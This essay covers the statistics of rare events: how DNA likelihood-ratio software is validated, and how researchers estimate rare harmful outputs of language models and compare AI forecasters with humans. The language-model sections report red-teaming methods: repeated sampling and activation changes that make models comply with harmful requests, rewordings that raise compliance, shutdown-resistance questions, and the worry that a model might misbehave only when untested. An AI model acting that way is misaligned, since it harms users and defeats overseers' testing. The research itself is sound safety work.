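*The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (Cuellar, 2025) describes the prosecutor's fallacy as treating the likelihood ratio as if it were the posterior odds, which is correct only if the prior odds are even. In one of its examples, a witness says that a thief had red hair and brown eyes, as 200 of a city's two million people do. The police charge one of the 200. The description is about 10,000 times more probable if this man is the thief than if he is not, but with no other evidence the prior odds are 1 to two million. The posterior odds are therefore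 about 1 to 200, or a probability of 0.5%.

DNA ratios are often large enough to overcome such low prior odds. With ten million possible sources, a ratio of a billion gives posterior odds of 100 to 1. But if the program should have reported a million, the correct posterior odds are 1 to 10. A juror therefore needs to know whether a reported billion is accurate to within a factor of a thousand.

### The Turing check

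The usual test of DNA software rests on a result credited to the mathematician Alan Turing: when a hypothesis is false, the likelihood ratio in its favour averages 1. To find the average among people who did not contribute, multiply each possible ratio by its probability under H₂ and add up the results:

Σ Pr(E | H₂) × Pr(E | H₁) / Pr(E | H₂) = Σ Pr(E | H₁) = 1

The probabilities under H₂ cancel, and the probabilities of all possible outcomes under H₁ add up to 1. (The sceptic's bets against a forecaster are fair for the same reason.) In the one-locus example, the average is 0.0004 × 58 + 0.0392 × 25, which is 1 apart from rounding.

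At most one non-contributor in x can therefore have a ratio of x or more, because a larger share would by itself push the average above 1.

One test described by the University of Washington used a DNA mixture from three people. Non-contributors had an average ratio of 0.91, and none reached 234,738, the highest ratio for a true contributor. An average slightly below 1 is unsurprising because much of the average comes from rare high values, which a limited sample can easily miss.

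A laboratory that compares a sample with a million known non-contributors can test likelihood ratios up to roughly a million. If ten of them have ratios above a million, the software that calculates them is probably overstating the evidence, because correct software would give at most one on average. But if none of the million reaches a billion, the laboratory can conclude only, by the rule of three, that fewer than about 3 in a million non-contributors would. A reported ratio of a billion could therefore correspond to a true ratio of only a few hundred thousand. Distinguishing a rate of one in a million from two in a million takes about eight million comparisons. Even comparing the sample with everyone alive would test ratios only up to about eight billion.

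### Errors that the average cannot reveal

The Turing check also misses some serious errors, even at moderate ratios. Suppose a faulty program assigns a weight of 0.99 instead of 0.7 to two copies of a, and 0.01 to the other possible genotype. The ratio for two copies of a rises from 58 to 1,256, but the average among non-contributors is still exactly 1 because the program divides each weight by the average weight in the population. The bound also holds, since only one person in 2,500 has two copies of a.

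Finding this error requires samples whose contributors are known. If the original weights are correct, 2.3% of the people who leave such a sample have two copies of allele a, compared with 0.04% of everyone else. The genotype is 58 times as common among contributors, whereas the faulty program implies 1,256 times. Comparing the two groups tests whether the program is calibrated, while the Turing check mainly tests whether its calculations are consistent and its population frequencies are right.

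### Importance sampling

Testing randomly chosen non-contributors is impractical when likelihood ratios can be very large. Almost all non-contributors have a ratio of 0, and the average is 1 only because a few have enormous ratios. Those few are so rare that a random sample will almost certainly miss them. Taylor, Curran and Buckleton (2017), in *Importance sampling allows Hd true tests of highly discriminating DNA profiles*, note that the number of simulated people required can run to tens of orders of magnitude, far more than computers can handle.

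They propose importance sampling, which oversamples rare cases and then corrects for the oversampling. In the one-locus example, 96% of random draws are genotypes without a, which give a ratio of 0. Importance sampling instead draws genotypes according to the program's weights. It draws two copies of a 70% of the time, although only 0.04% of people have them, so each such draw counts as 0.0004/0.7, or about 0.0006 of a person. It draws one a and another variant the other 30% of the time, and each of those draws counts as 0.0392/0.3, or about 0.13 of a person.

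In a test reported by the University of Washington, with two contributors and a full set of loci, 1,000 simulations were equivalent to about 10²¹ random ones. The average ratio was 1.12. One true contributor had a ratio of 6.5 × 10¹⁶, and the simulation implied that one non-contributor in 4.3 × 10¹⁷ would have a ratio at least that high, which is within Turing's bound. Taylor and colleagues conclude that importance sampling makes the test possible for any DNA profile, however distinctive.

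The test can reach such numbers because it relies on the model it is supposed to check. It never draws a genotype that the program has ruled out, so it can't show that the program was wrong to rule it out. It also calculates the rarity of each profile by multiplying the same population frequencies that the program uses for the ratio. If those frequencies are wrong, or if the loci are not independent, both the ratio and the test will be wrong. The test validates only the program's arithmetic, although the University of Washington's slides describe the method as close to real-time validation of the exact case.

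A suspect's brother is much more likely than a stranger to match, because brothers share far more DNA. The same slides give a ratio of 8.8 × 10¹⁸ for one single-person profile if the alternative source is unrelated to the suspect, and a test on simulated strangers would have supported that figure. If the alternative source could be anyone in the United States, including the suspect's relatives, the ratio falls to about 10¹⁵. For a population the size of Washington DC it falls to 2 × 10¹², because relatives make up a larger share of a small population.

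Likelihood ratios are much smaller when analysts can't multiply the frequencies of separate loci. They can't do this for the Y chromosome because sons inherit it from their fathers almost unchanged, so its loci are not independent. *A Decision-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Likelihood Ratio Methods* (Cereda, Corradi and Viscardi, 2026) compares nine ways to calculate a ratio when the matching profile is missing from the database. The simplest adds the crime sample to the database and counts how often the profile appears, which gives a ratio of n + 1 for a database of n men, or 20,001 for 20,000 men. A more cautious version of the count gives about half that. Both ratios depend only on the size of the database, and larger ones have to come from a model of how the profiles vary.

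### Are reported ratios calibrated?

*Are reported likelihood ratios well calibrated?* (Hannig, Riman and colleagues, 2019) tested the likelihood ratios that two programs gave for contributors and non-contributors to DNA samples. The samples were two- and three-person mixtures from PROVEDIt, a research collection in which the contributors are known. If a program is calibrated, a likelihood ratio of 100 occurs 100 times as often among contributors as among non-contributors.

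Both programs, which the paper does not name, seemed to overstate the evidence against suspects. One overstated it more as the ratios grew, and the other overstated it by a little less than a factor of ten. In the example with ten million possible sources, a tenfold error would turn correct posterior odds of 10 to 1 into 100 to 1.

The evidence for this is weakest for the largest ratios. Few non-contributors had high ratios, so Hannig and colleagues extended the data with a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard curve for the tails of distributions. They state that there is too little data for anyone to show whether large ratios are calibrated. The paper is short, pools the two kinds of mixture and doesn't report how many comparisons it used. It gives good reason to test each program, but its figures may not apply to other programs or samples.

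Other researchers have compared programs with each other. According to *DNA Mixture Deconvolution* (2026), the ratios from STRmix and a rival program, EuroForMix, generally differ by less than a factor of ten on mixtures. But the difference can occasionally be enormous. *A diagnosis of the primary difference between EuroForMix and STRmix™* (Buckleton, Susik and colleagues, 2023) describes a sample from four people that looks as if it came from three. Researchers invented a non-contributor by combining variants from the true contributors. One version of EuroForMix gave this invented person a ratio of about 5 million, while STRmix gave a ratio of less than a billionth.

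They trace the difference to how the programs handle unknown quantities, such as how much DNA each person left. EuroForMix usually picks the values that best fit the peaks, separately for each hypothesis. With the invented person included, its best fit had three equal contributors. Without that person, its best fit had two contributors in a ratio of about 2 to 1 and a third who left almost nothing. STRmix instead averages over the possible values.

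The Turing check can detect this problem. The average of everyone's separate best fits is never lower than the best single fit to the average, so non-contributors' ratios will average at least 1, and usually more. The lead author helped develop STRmix, and Gill and colleagues point out that such a contrived non-contributor would be rare in real cases, but neither point affects the mathematics. STRmix's caution also lowered the ratios for two true contributors to the same sample, which were about 2,000 to 3,000, compared with about 2 billion in EuroForMix.

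Buckleton and colleagues emphasise that comparing programs can't show which one is right. Similarly, if two weather forecasters disagree, only their past records can show which to believe. German experts have advised laboratories to call any ratio below a million inconclusive, partly because four programs had differed by a factor of 10,000 on the same samples. This threshold leaves a wide margin for error, but it means that the ratios laboratories may report as evidence are mostly too large to check directly against known non-contributors.

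### Does a likelihood ratio have a true value?

Statisticians disagree about whether an expert should report a margin of error with a likelihood ratio. Lund and Iyer (2017), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argue in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* that one is needed. They point out that jurors following Bayes' rule would use their own likelihood ratios, and that the rule gives no reason to adopt an expert's. The expert's ratio depends on choices of model and data that another competent expert might make differently. Lund and Iyer therefore want experts to state several sets of criteria for a reasonable model, from loose to strict, and to report the range of ratios that each set allows.

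Others reply that there is no true ratio for such a range to contain. *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* (Hicks, Buckleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the probabilities behind a ratio as personal, since they depend on what the expert knows, is told and assumes. On this view, experts assign a ratio instead of estimating one, and the ratio already includes their uncertainty. Suppose an expert thinks a stranger's chance of matching is equally likely to be one in a million or one in a billion. The average chance is about one in two million, so the ratio is about two million. A juror can multiply prior odds by that number but not by a range.

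The reply is correct about how one person should reason, but it doesn't address Lund and Iyer's point that another expert might reach a different number. Gill and colleagues report a study in which forensic scientists analysed the same sample with STRmix. Of 173 responses, nine wrongly excluded a true contributor, and the rest gave likelihood ratios from about 20,000 to 4 million. Most of that spread came from the settings the scientists used to read the peaks before running STRmix.

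The two sides don't have to agree on whether a true ratio exists to check a program's record, because even a personal probability can be compared with outcomes. Buckleton and colleagues also regard calibration as the way to find out which programs are reliable. But NIST concluded in a 2021 draft review that there was too little public data for outsiders to assess how reliable the methods for DNA mixtures are. The developers of STRmix responded by publishing more of their data.

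### How far test results should move a juror

Lund and Iyer (2024), in *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations*, calculate how much such records help an imaginary juror called Alice. Their example uses a fingerprint, but the same reasoning applies to DNA. An expert tells Alice that a print from a burglary is the suspect's. She assumes that experts have some skill but has no idea how much. Averaging over every level of skill she considers possible, she expects an expert to declare a match in 8 of 15 cases when the prints come from the same finger and in 2 of 15 when they don't, so her likelihood ratio is only 4.

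The expert then shows her results from a real study of fingerprint examiners:

| | Identification | Inconclusive | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same finger | 3,663 | 1,856 | 450 |
| Different fingers | 6 | 455 | 3,622 |

Examiners declared a match in 61.4% of comparisons from the same finger and 0.147% of those from different fingers, so declared matches were about 418 times as common when the prints came from the same finger. Alice's ratio rises only to 358, because six false matches are too few to fully outweigh her initial doubts.

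If the expert instead reports a ratio of a billion without any test results, Alice's own ratio is only about 2. That exact figure depends on assumptions that Lund and Iyer chose for convenience, but their general point that more extreme ratios need more data does not. Suppose Alice starts by thinking that every possible false match rate is equally likely, and then learns that n comparisons between different people produced no false matches. She will put the chance of a false match in the next comparison at 1/(n + 2), so her ratio can't exceed n + 2. To reach a billion on test results alone, she would need about a billion comparisons.

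### Laboratory error

A suspect's DNA can also match because someone made a mistake. A technician may swap two tubes, contaminate a sample or enter a result under the wrong name. If m is the chance that a stranger really has the matching profile and e is the chance that an error produces a false match with the suspect, the ratio for a reported match is about

1 / (m + e)

With m at one in a billion and e at one in 10,000, the ratio is just under 10,000. Testing more loci might reduce m to one in 10²⁸, but the ratio would still be about 10,000. *Interpretation of DNA evidence as a paradigm for speaker recognition* suggests that a reasonable juror may consider a recording error far more likely than a chance match. The same reasoning applies to any calculation that may itself be wrong, including estimates of the risk of human extinction.

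The programs leave e out. They calculate how well the peaks fit the suspect's profile, assuming the peaks came from the right sample. Gill and colleagues mention that Adam Scott was wrongfully arrested after a laboratory accidentally reused plates that had held DNA samples. Better software would not have prevented the arrest, because Scott's DNA was on the plate.

The figure of one in 10,000 is an illustration, and the real rate will differ between laboratories and kinds of error. Some errors help the suspect by hiding a true match. Testing a second sample, collected and handled separately, can catch many of the errors that produce a false match. A laboratory would need about 30,000 tests without a false match to show, by the rule of three, that its rate is below one in 10,000. The tests would also have to be blind, with samples that staff could not tell from real casework, because people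 may take more care when they know they are being tested.

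## Estimating how often a language model will produce a rare output

A developer can run a language model as often as the budget allows, whereas no laboratory can test enough people to check a DNA ratio of 10²⁸. If a model fails on one query in a million, a test of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of including a failure, while a billion queries from users will produce about 1,000 failures. To show before release with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million queries without a failure, by the rule of three, and someone would have to judge every answer.

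Researchers are therefore looking for ways to estimate such rates from far fewer runs, a field that *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as "still in its infancy". They test their methods where they can also find the true rate by brute force, usually on small models or on failures that are not very rare.

### A benchmark with known answers

Wu and Hilton (2024) named this problem low-probability estimation in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. The task is to estimate how often a model's output has some property, over inputs from a precisely defined source, when the property is too rare to show up in random samples.

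Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step a model scores every token in its vocabulary, and Wu and Hilton had their models always output the highest-scoring token. The rare event was a model outputting a particular target token after a random input. They used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight sources of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters (the digits and the letters a to f) or jumbled English words.

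To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion (2³²) random inputs from each source. For each combination of model and source, they picked up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 model runs, too few for even the most common of these tokens to appear once on average.

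### Searching for inputs or recombining activations

Wu and Hilton's first family of methods is importance sampling, which forensic scientists also use to test DNA software. These methods oversample inputs that make the target output more likely. One method changes how often each token appears, separately at each position. Another repeatedly modifies a whole input, replacing one token at each step, so it can also find combinations of tokens that produce the target. For example, the target may appear only when the last two tokens are the same.

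Importance sampling works only if it finds inputs that produce the target output, and sometimes finding them is infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. It is infeasible to find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate because hashes behave like random numbers.

The second family of methods extrapolates from activations, the numbers a model computes internally. Just before the last step, these models represent an input as 512 numbers. The main method splits each list of 512 into two uncorrelated parts, then combines the first part from one input with the second part from another. This turns 65,000 inputs into 4.3 billion combinations, and the estimate is the share that would produce the target.

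Suppose the target appears only when both parts are unusual, and each part is unusual once in 30,000 inputs. If the parts are independent, the target has a probability of about one in 900 million. A sample of 65,000 inputs will almost certainly not contain it, but will contain about two unusual first parts and two unusual second parts, so recombining the parts produces a few hits. But if an unusual first part makes an unusual second part ten times as likely, the true probability is ten times the estimate. This kind of dependence can exist even when the parts are uncorrelated. If the target depends on only one of the parts, recombination does not help.

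The table shows the typical error of each method as a factor, calculated from Wu and Hilton's mean squared errors on a logarithmic scale. An entry of 5 means that estimates were typically about five times too high or too low.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same guess for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Normal curve fitted to the target's score | 11 | 12 | 12 |
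| Recombining activations | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, position by position | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Importance sampling, whole inputs | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Importance sampling did best. Recombination improved with more samples but levelled off while still worse than importance sampling, so the independence assumption must be causing much of recombination's error. Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation methods because developers could use them to lower the estimated probability of a failure by training the model, without finding an input that causes the failure.

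These errors are also smaller than a user would get in practice, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. A user would not know those probabilities.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. It needs a score that shows how close a case is to failure, such as how far the target token is from first place. Suppose a tester starts with 1,000 random cases and keeps the 100 that come closest. The tester copies these until there are 1,000 again, then changes each copy slightly at random, rejecting any change that takes it back below the level the 100 had reached. A tenth of the new cases will get closer still, and the tester repeats the process with them. If the sixth level is the failure itself, the estimated probability is

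0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000001

or one in a million. This follows from the rule that the probability of reaching the last level is the probability of reaching the first, times the probability of reaching the second from the first, and so on.

Under ideal conditions, the estimate in this example has a standard error of about 23%. Random sampling would need about 18 million cases to match that, whereas splitting uses 6,000 plus the random changes. But small biases multiply across steps, so if each step's probability is estimated as 0.12 instead of 0.1, the final estimate is about three times the true value.

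Splitting is awkward to apply to text because a token can't be changed slightly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) therefore makes the changes to activations, which are continuous. At each level, the method keeps the best 40% of 2,000 cases and makes 900 small moves per case before moving to the next level.

The method decides which moves to accept based on how common each activation is, which Parulekar and Liu estimate by fitting a probability curve to activations from ordinary inputs. As with the weather forecasts, the shape of this curve matters most in the tail. They tested 12 target tokens on hexadecimal inputs. With a normal distribution, 92% of the estimates were at least a thousand times too low. That share fell to 8% with the heavier-tailed curve they chose as their standard, and to zero with an even heavier tail. A user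 could not have told which curve to choose from the ordinary inputs alone. The method can also count activations that no actual text would produce.

### What an estimate of zero should cost

A method that finds no failures usually reports a probability of zero, which common scores handle badly. Squared error, like the Brier score, barely penalises this estimate when the true probability is tiny. Scores based on logarithms or ratios, including the one Wu and Hilton mainly used, become infinite at zero. They avoided this by fitting a curve that replaced each zero with a small positive number, but choosing a good number required knowing the true probabilities.

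Parulekar and Liu propose a proper scoring rule that stays finite. For a true probability q and an estimate p, the penalty is

q^(α − 2) × ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from q to p

The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when p is zero. The factor in front keeps the penalty for a tenfold error about the same whether the event happens once in 100,000 cases or once in a billion. The exponent α determines how heavily the rule penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. The rule penalizes both equally when α is 1.5 and penalizes underestimates more when α is higher. With α = 2 and no ε, the rule is the same as Wu and Hilton's.

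| Error | Penalty at α = 1.5 | Penalty at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |

(These penalties leave out the small effect of ε.)

The price decides which method wins. The next table gives average penalties on Wu and Hilton's benchmark, where lower is better.

| Model | Splitting, α = 1.5 | Recombination, α = 1.5 | Splitting, α = 2 | Recombination, α = 2 |
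|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 17 | 67 | 670 | 8 |
| Two layers | 51 | 54 | 20,500 | 2,017 |
| Four layers | 28 | 47 | 4,547 | 857 |

Recombination tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting is more accurate on average, but its errors vary more and a few of its estimates are far too low. Splitting does better than recombination, or about as well, when underestimates and overestimates are penalized equally. If underestimates are penalized more, those few very low estimates make up most of splitting's average penalty. In the two-layer model, hexadecimal inputs account for 93% of splitting's penalty at α = 2.

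Parulekar and Liu suggest that an audit for catastrophic risks may prefer recombination, which tends to overestimate, while a user who wants to avoid false alarms may prefer splitting. But recombination can also underestimate. Its average penalty at α = 2 was 14,600 on hexadecimal inputs to the two-layer model, and only severe underestimates can produce a penalty that large. A method that tends to overestimate on one benchmark may not do so on another model.

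The new rule also reverses Wu and Hilton's main result. Without the fitted curve, importance sampling has by far the worst average score, between 225 and 707 at α = 1.5, because it often finds no triggering input and gives an estimate of zero. With the value of ε used here, an estimate of zero scores about 30 if the true probability is one in a billion and about 1,100 if it is one in a million. A larger ε would reduce both scores. Parulekar and Liu also corrected an error in the recombination program, which improved its results.

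Even the ground-truth probabilities in this benchmark are uncertain. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured probability has a relative standard error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu left out the tokens with the fewest appearances, splitting no longer consistently beat recombination at α = 1.5, especially in the two-layer model.

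Splitting also takes 300 to 400 times as long as recombination. By Parulekar and Liu's count of operations, one estimate for the two-layer model uses about as much computing as eight million random runs. The same random runs can estimate the probabilities of all the targets, but splitting has to be repeated for each one. Estimating all 256 targets by splitting would therefore take about half as much computing as the 4.3 billion random runs used to establish the true probabilities. Splitting should compare better for deeper models, because it works only on the last step, while random runs have to go through every layer.

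### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Developers usually worry about whole answers to realistic queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, estimates how the danger grows as a model answers more queries. A model can answer the same query differently each time, so the paper defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 and answers harmfully once has an elicitation probability of about 0.1%. One answer to it would probably look safe, but the elicitation probability shows how close the model came to answering harmfully.

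As a model receives more queries, the highest elicitation probability among them rises. To forecast how fast, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The method plots each of the ten highest scores in the test against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. It then fits a straight line through the ten points and extends the line to rarer queries.

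A straight line on this plot means that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻¹², and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁶. The exponent has halved, so extending the line gives 10⁻³ for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 10⁻¹·⁵, or about 3%, for the riskiest in 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would almost certainly not have produced the output.

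Extreme value theory gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that becomes straight on this plot, which is why Jones and colleagues call their forecast the Gumbel-tail method. They argue only by analogy that language models should belong to this type. As developers train a model for longer, the logarithm of its average error falls linearly with the logarithm of the amount of training, and picking the riskiest of many queries resembles a training process that looks for failures. If the scores belonged to one of the other types, the line would eventually bend.

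### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used between 100 and 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computing, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence per topic, which they could compute directly from the model's token probabilities. The baseline fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, whereas their method fitted a line to the top ten.

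| | Gumbel-tail method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The Gumbel-tail forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. But its average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of thousands on average. The average error fell from 2.0 powers of ten with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000, while the baseline barely improved.

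The Gumbel-tail method had a larger advantage when Jones and colleagues forecast how many queries would be dangerous. They set a threshold, such as a 50% chance of a key word in the harmful sentence, and looked at tests in which too few queries had crossed it to measure the rate directly. The Gumbel-tail method estimated the share that would cross it to within a factor of six or seven on average. The baseline was off by a factor of thousands because its curve was fitted mainly to ordinary cases and got the tail wrong, as in the weather studies.

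A model can also fail because many queries each carry a small risk. If a million queries each have an elicitation probability of one in a million, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. The Gumbel-tail method had an average error of 1.3 powers of ten in estimating this combined risk, compared with 2.5 for the baseline.

The specific sentence is a poor proxy for harm, because a model can give the same information in other words. Jones and colleagues therefore also sampled whole answers from a smaller model and checked them for the key word. When every test query had an elicitation probability below 50% but a later query exceeded 50%, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time. They also asked a model multiple-choice questions, such as whether it would resist a shutdown, and varied the instructions it received first. When none of the tested instructions had made the unwanted choice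 more likely than not, the forecast of the highest probability was off by 14 percentage points on average, only a modest improvement on the baseline's 18.

### The same query, ten thousand times

Measuring an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 by sampling takes tens of thousands of answers to a single query. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that testing one answer per request can miss harmful outputs. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, but with 74% at least once when it gave 10,000 random answers to each. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 18%. Repeated sampling can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B complied with fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but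 with more after about 1,000 answers per request.

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by applying importance sampling to answers instead of inputs. They alter the model's activations to make it less likely to refuse, sample answers from this altered model, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000.

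The comparison covers only moderately rare failures. In 10,000 answers, a failure with a probability of one in 10,000 appears once on average, and Angell and colleagues left out any query for which brute force found no failures. Nobody has checked their method's far smaller estimates, one of which is five in a trillion. Another language model judges which answers are harmful, and at such low probabilities its errors matter too, just as laboratory errors limit a DNA match. If the judge overlooks a kind of harm, the estimate will be too low regardless of the number of samples. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, the estimate for a true rate of one in a million will be about a hundred times too high.

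Other methods published in 2026 are meant to work without an altered model or without known failures. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model but repeatedly shift their sampling toward unfinished answers that seem likely to end in the rare event, much as splitting does. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that some earlier methods need examples of the failure to start from, and that finding them can itself be a rare-event problem.

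### When real use differs from the test

Jones and colleagues drew their test queries and their simulated deployment from the same source, so their results show only how well the method works for a larger number of queries. Users also send kinds of queries that were not tested. Suppose a model fails once in 100 million queries of the kind tested, but one user query in 1,000 is of another kind, on which it fails once in 1,000. The overall failure rate is then about one in a million, which is a hundred times higher than even a perfect estimate for the tested kind.

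Small differences in wording can have this effect. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safety training. For one request, the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would comply rose from about one in a million to 19% in the worst rewording. Picking the worst of 25 rewordings is bound to give a high estimate, but the researchers did find harmful answers within fewer attempts when they sampled answers to the riskiest rewordings directly.

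Angell and colleagues also used some of these rewordings to predict the highest risk among the rest, with good results. This was an easy test because the second group was only about twice as large as the first, and they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both. Developers can get closer to real use by sampling past queries or running a limited trial, as Jones and colleagues suggest, but people who want harmful answers will change their queries in response to the model.

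### When the tail changes shape

Fitting a straight line to the ten riskiest test queries can't reveal a cause of failure that doesn't affect any of the test queries. For example, a model might misbehave only when a query contains a certain phrase, which one query in ten million does. The scores from 1,000 ordinary queries would show no sign of the problem, and the ten points could still lie on a straight line. Wu and Hilton have a related worry, that a model might recognise when it is being tested and misbehave only in real use. They suggest estimating its failure rate over a range of inputs wide enough to include anything it might receive after release, but no current method can do this for realistic inputs.

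Even without a separate cause, a small error in the slope produces a larger error in the forecast the further the line is extended. In the earlier example, the exponent halved with each tenfold increase in queries, which gave 3% for the riskiest query in 100,000. If the exponent instead shrinks to 60% of its previous value with each tenfold increase beyond 1,000 queries, the figure is 0.7%. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for at most about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. They expect the line to continue to billions of queries, but extrapolating from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase.

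Nobody knows the exact probabilities of such rare outputs for large models. Wu and Hilton's benchmark has exact probabilities because its models have at most four layers and its failures are single tokens, and Parulekar and Liu say that their results may not carry over to modern models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often ten models with public weights and two leading commercial models will use extreme amounts of computing resources. It also notes that OpenAI's method of simulating real use before release becomes imprecise when a behaviour is rare enough. A developer who forecasts one failure per billion queries can check the forecast against actual failures only after the model has answered several billion queries, and only if someone notices the failures.

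## AI forecasters on live questions and in simulated worlds

AI systems now forecast events such as elections and interest rate decisions about as accurately as the best human forecasters. Each of these events happens only once, though a developer can run a language model millions of times.

### Level with the professionals

The forecasting website Metaculus runs a series of tournaments called FutureEval, in which developers enter AI programs known as bots. Ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions, and Metaculus compares them as a team with a team of the ten best bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bots score

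100 × ln(b / h)

where b is the probability the bot team gave to what happened and h is the probability the human team gave. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score per question:

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
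| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the professionals typically gave about 22% more probability to what happened than the bots did. At −0.26, they gave 0.3% more. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the summer gap about 93% of the time (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. But *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in a separate Metaculus competition in August 2026. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company.

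The second main comparison is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Its human benchmark is a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. About half of its questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and software generates the rest from datasets such as share prices. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for the top system, from the company Cassi AI, was 0.41. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values of 0.14 to 0.16, so a real difference is more plausible for them.

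The human forecasts in this comparison are few and old. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of the ForecastBench data, counts 39 superforecasters, who each forecast once, in July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions and 521 of their dataset questions had resolved. AI entries had up to 3,076 resolved market questions, none of them among the 57, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that superforecasters normally work in teams and update their forecasts, while the 2024 group worked largely alone and updated little. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute itself warns that the comparison becomes less reliable with time.

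ForecastBench also shows forecasters the market's price, which is in effect the market's probability. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries scored worse than the price they had been shown, and that none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of entries tested. A Cassi system and the superforecasters' median came closest. If a system repeats a market price of 99%, its record measures the market's calibration rather than the system's own judgement.

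### How many forecasts were nearly certain

The Forecasting Research Institute and Dominus don't report how many forecasts were above 99% or below 1%, or how often those forecasts were wrong. However, Dominus found that half of the market questions were priced within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, and that the superforecasters' questions included fewer of these than average, so the superforecasters had at most about 28 such questions. Even if they gave 99% to the right answer on all 28, the true failure rate could still be as high as 10%.

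The AI entries with the most resolved questions have about 1,500 near-certain forecasts. That would be enough to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 2%, since the formula used earlier requires about 800 independent forecasts, but it is too few to check a claim of 99.9%. The forecasts are public, so anyone could count the failures. The official score is little help here because it is based on the Brier score, which changes very little with errors near 0% and 100%. If the market gives 2% to a set of events whose true probability is 0.5%, a forecaster who knows this gains about 0.0002 per question. Cassi's average lead over the market price was 0.022, about a hundred times as much.

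Metaculus has fewer questions but uses a logarithmic score, which is more sensitive to such errors. In the spring 2026 season, which Wilson (2026) analyses in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, the two teams shared 99 questions, 63 of them yes-or-no. The margin of error on the average score was about 3.6 points either way. If the bots had forecast 99.9% and the professionals 99% on all 99 questions, the bots would have led by 0.9 points if every event happened and trailed by 1.4 if one did not. Both results fall within the margin of error, so the tournament could not have shown which team was better calibrated.

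Waiting for more questions would take too long, because developers replace their models within months. Telling a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% takes 8,000 forecasts, even if every forecast is at 99.9%. At 63 yes-or-no questions a season and three seasons a year, the professionals and bots would need 42 years to forecast on that many of the same questions.

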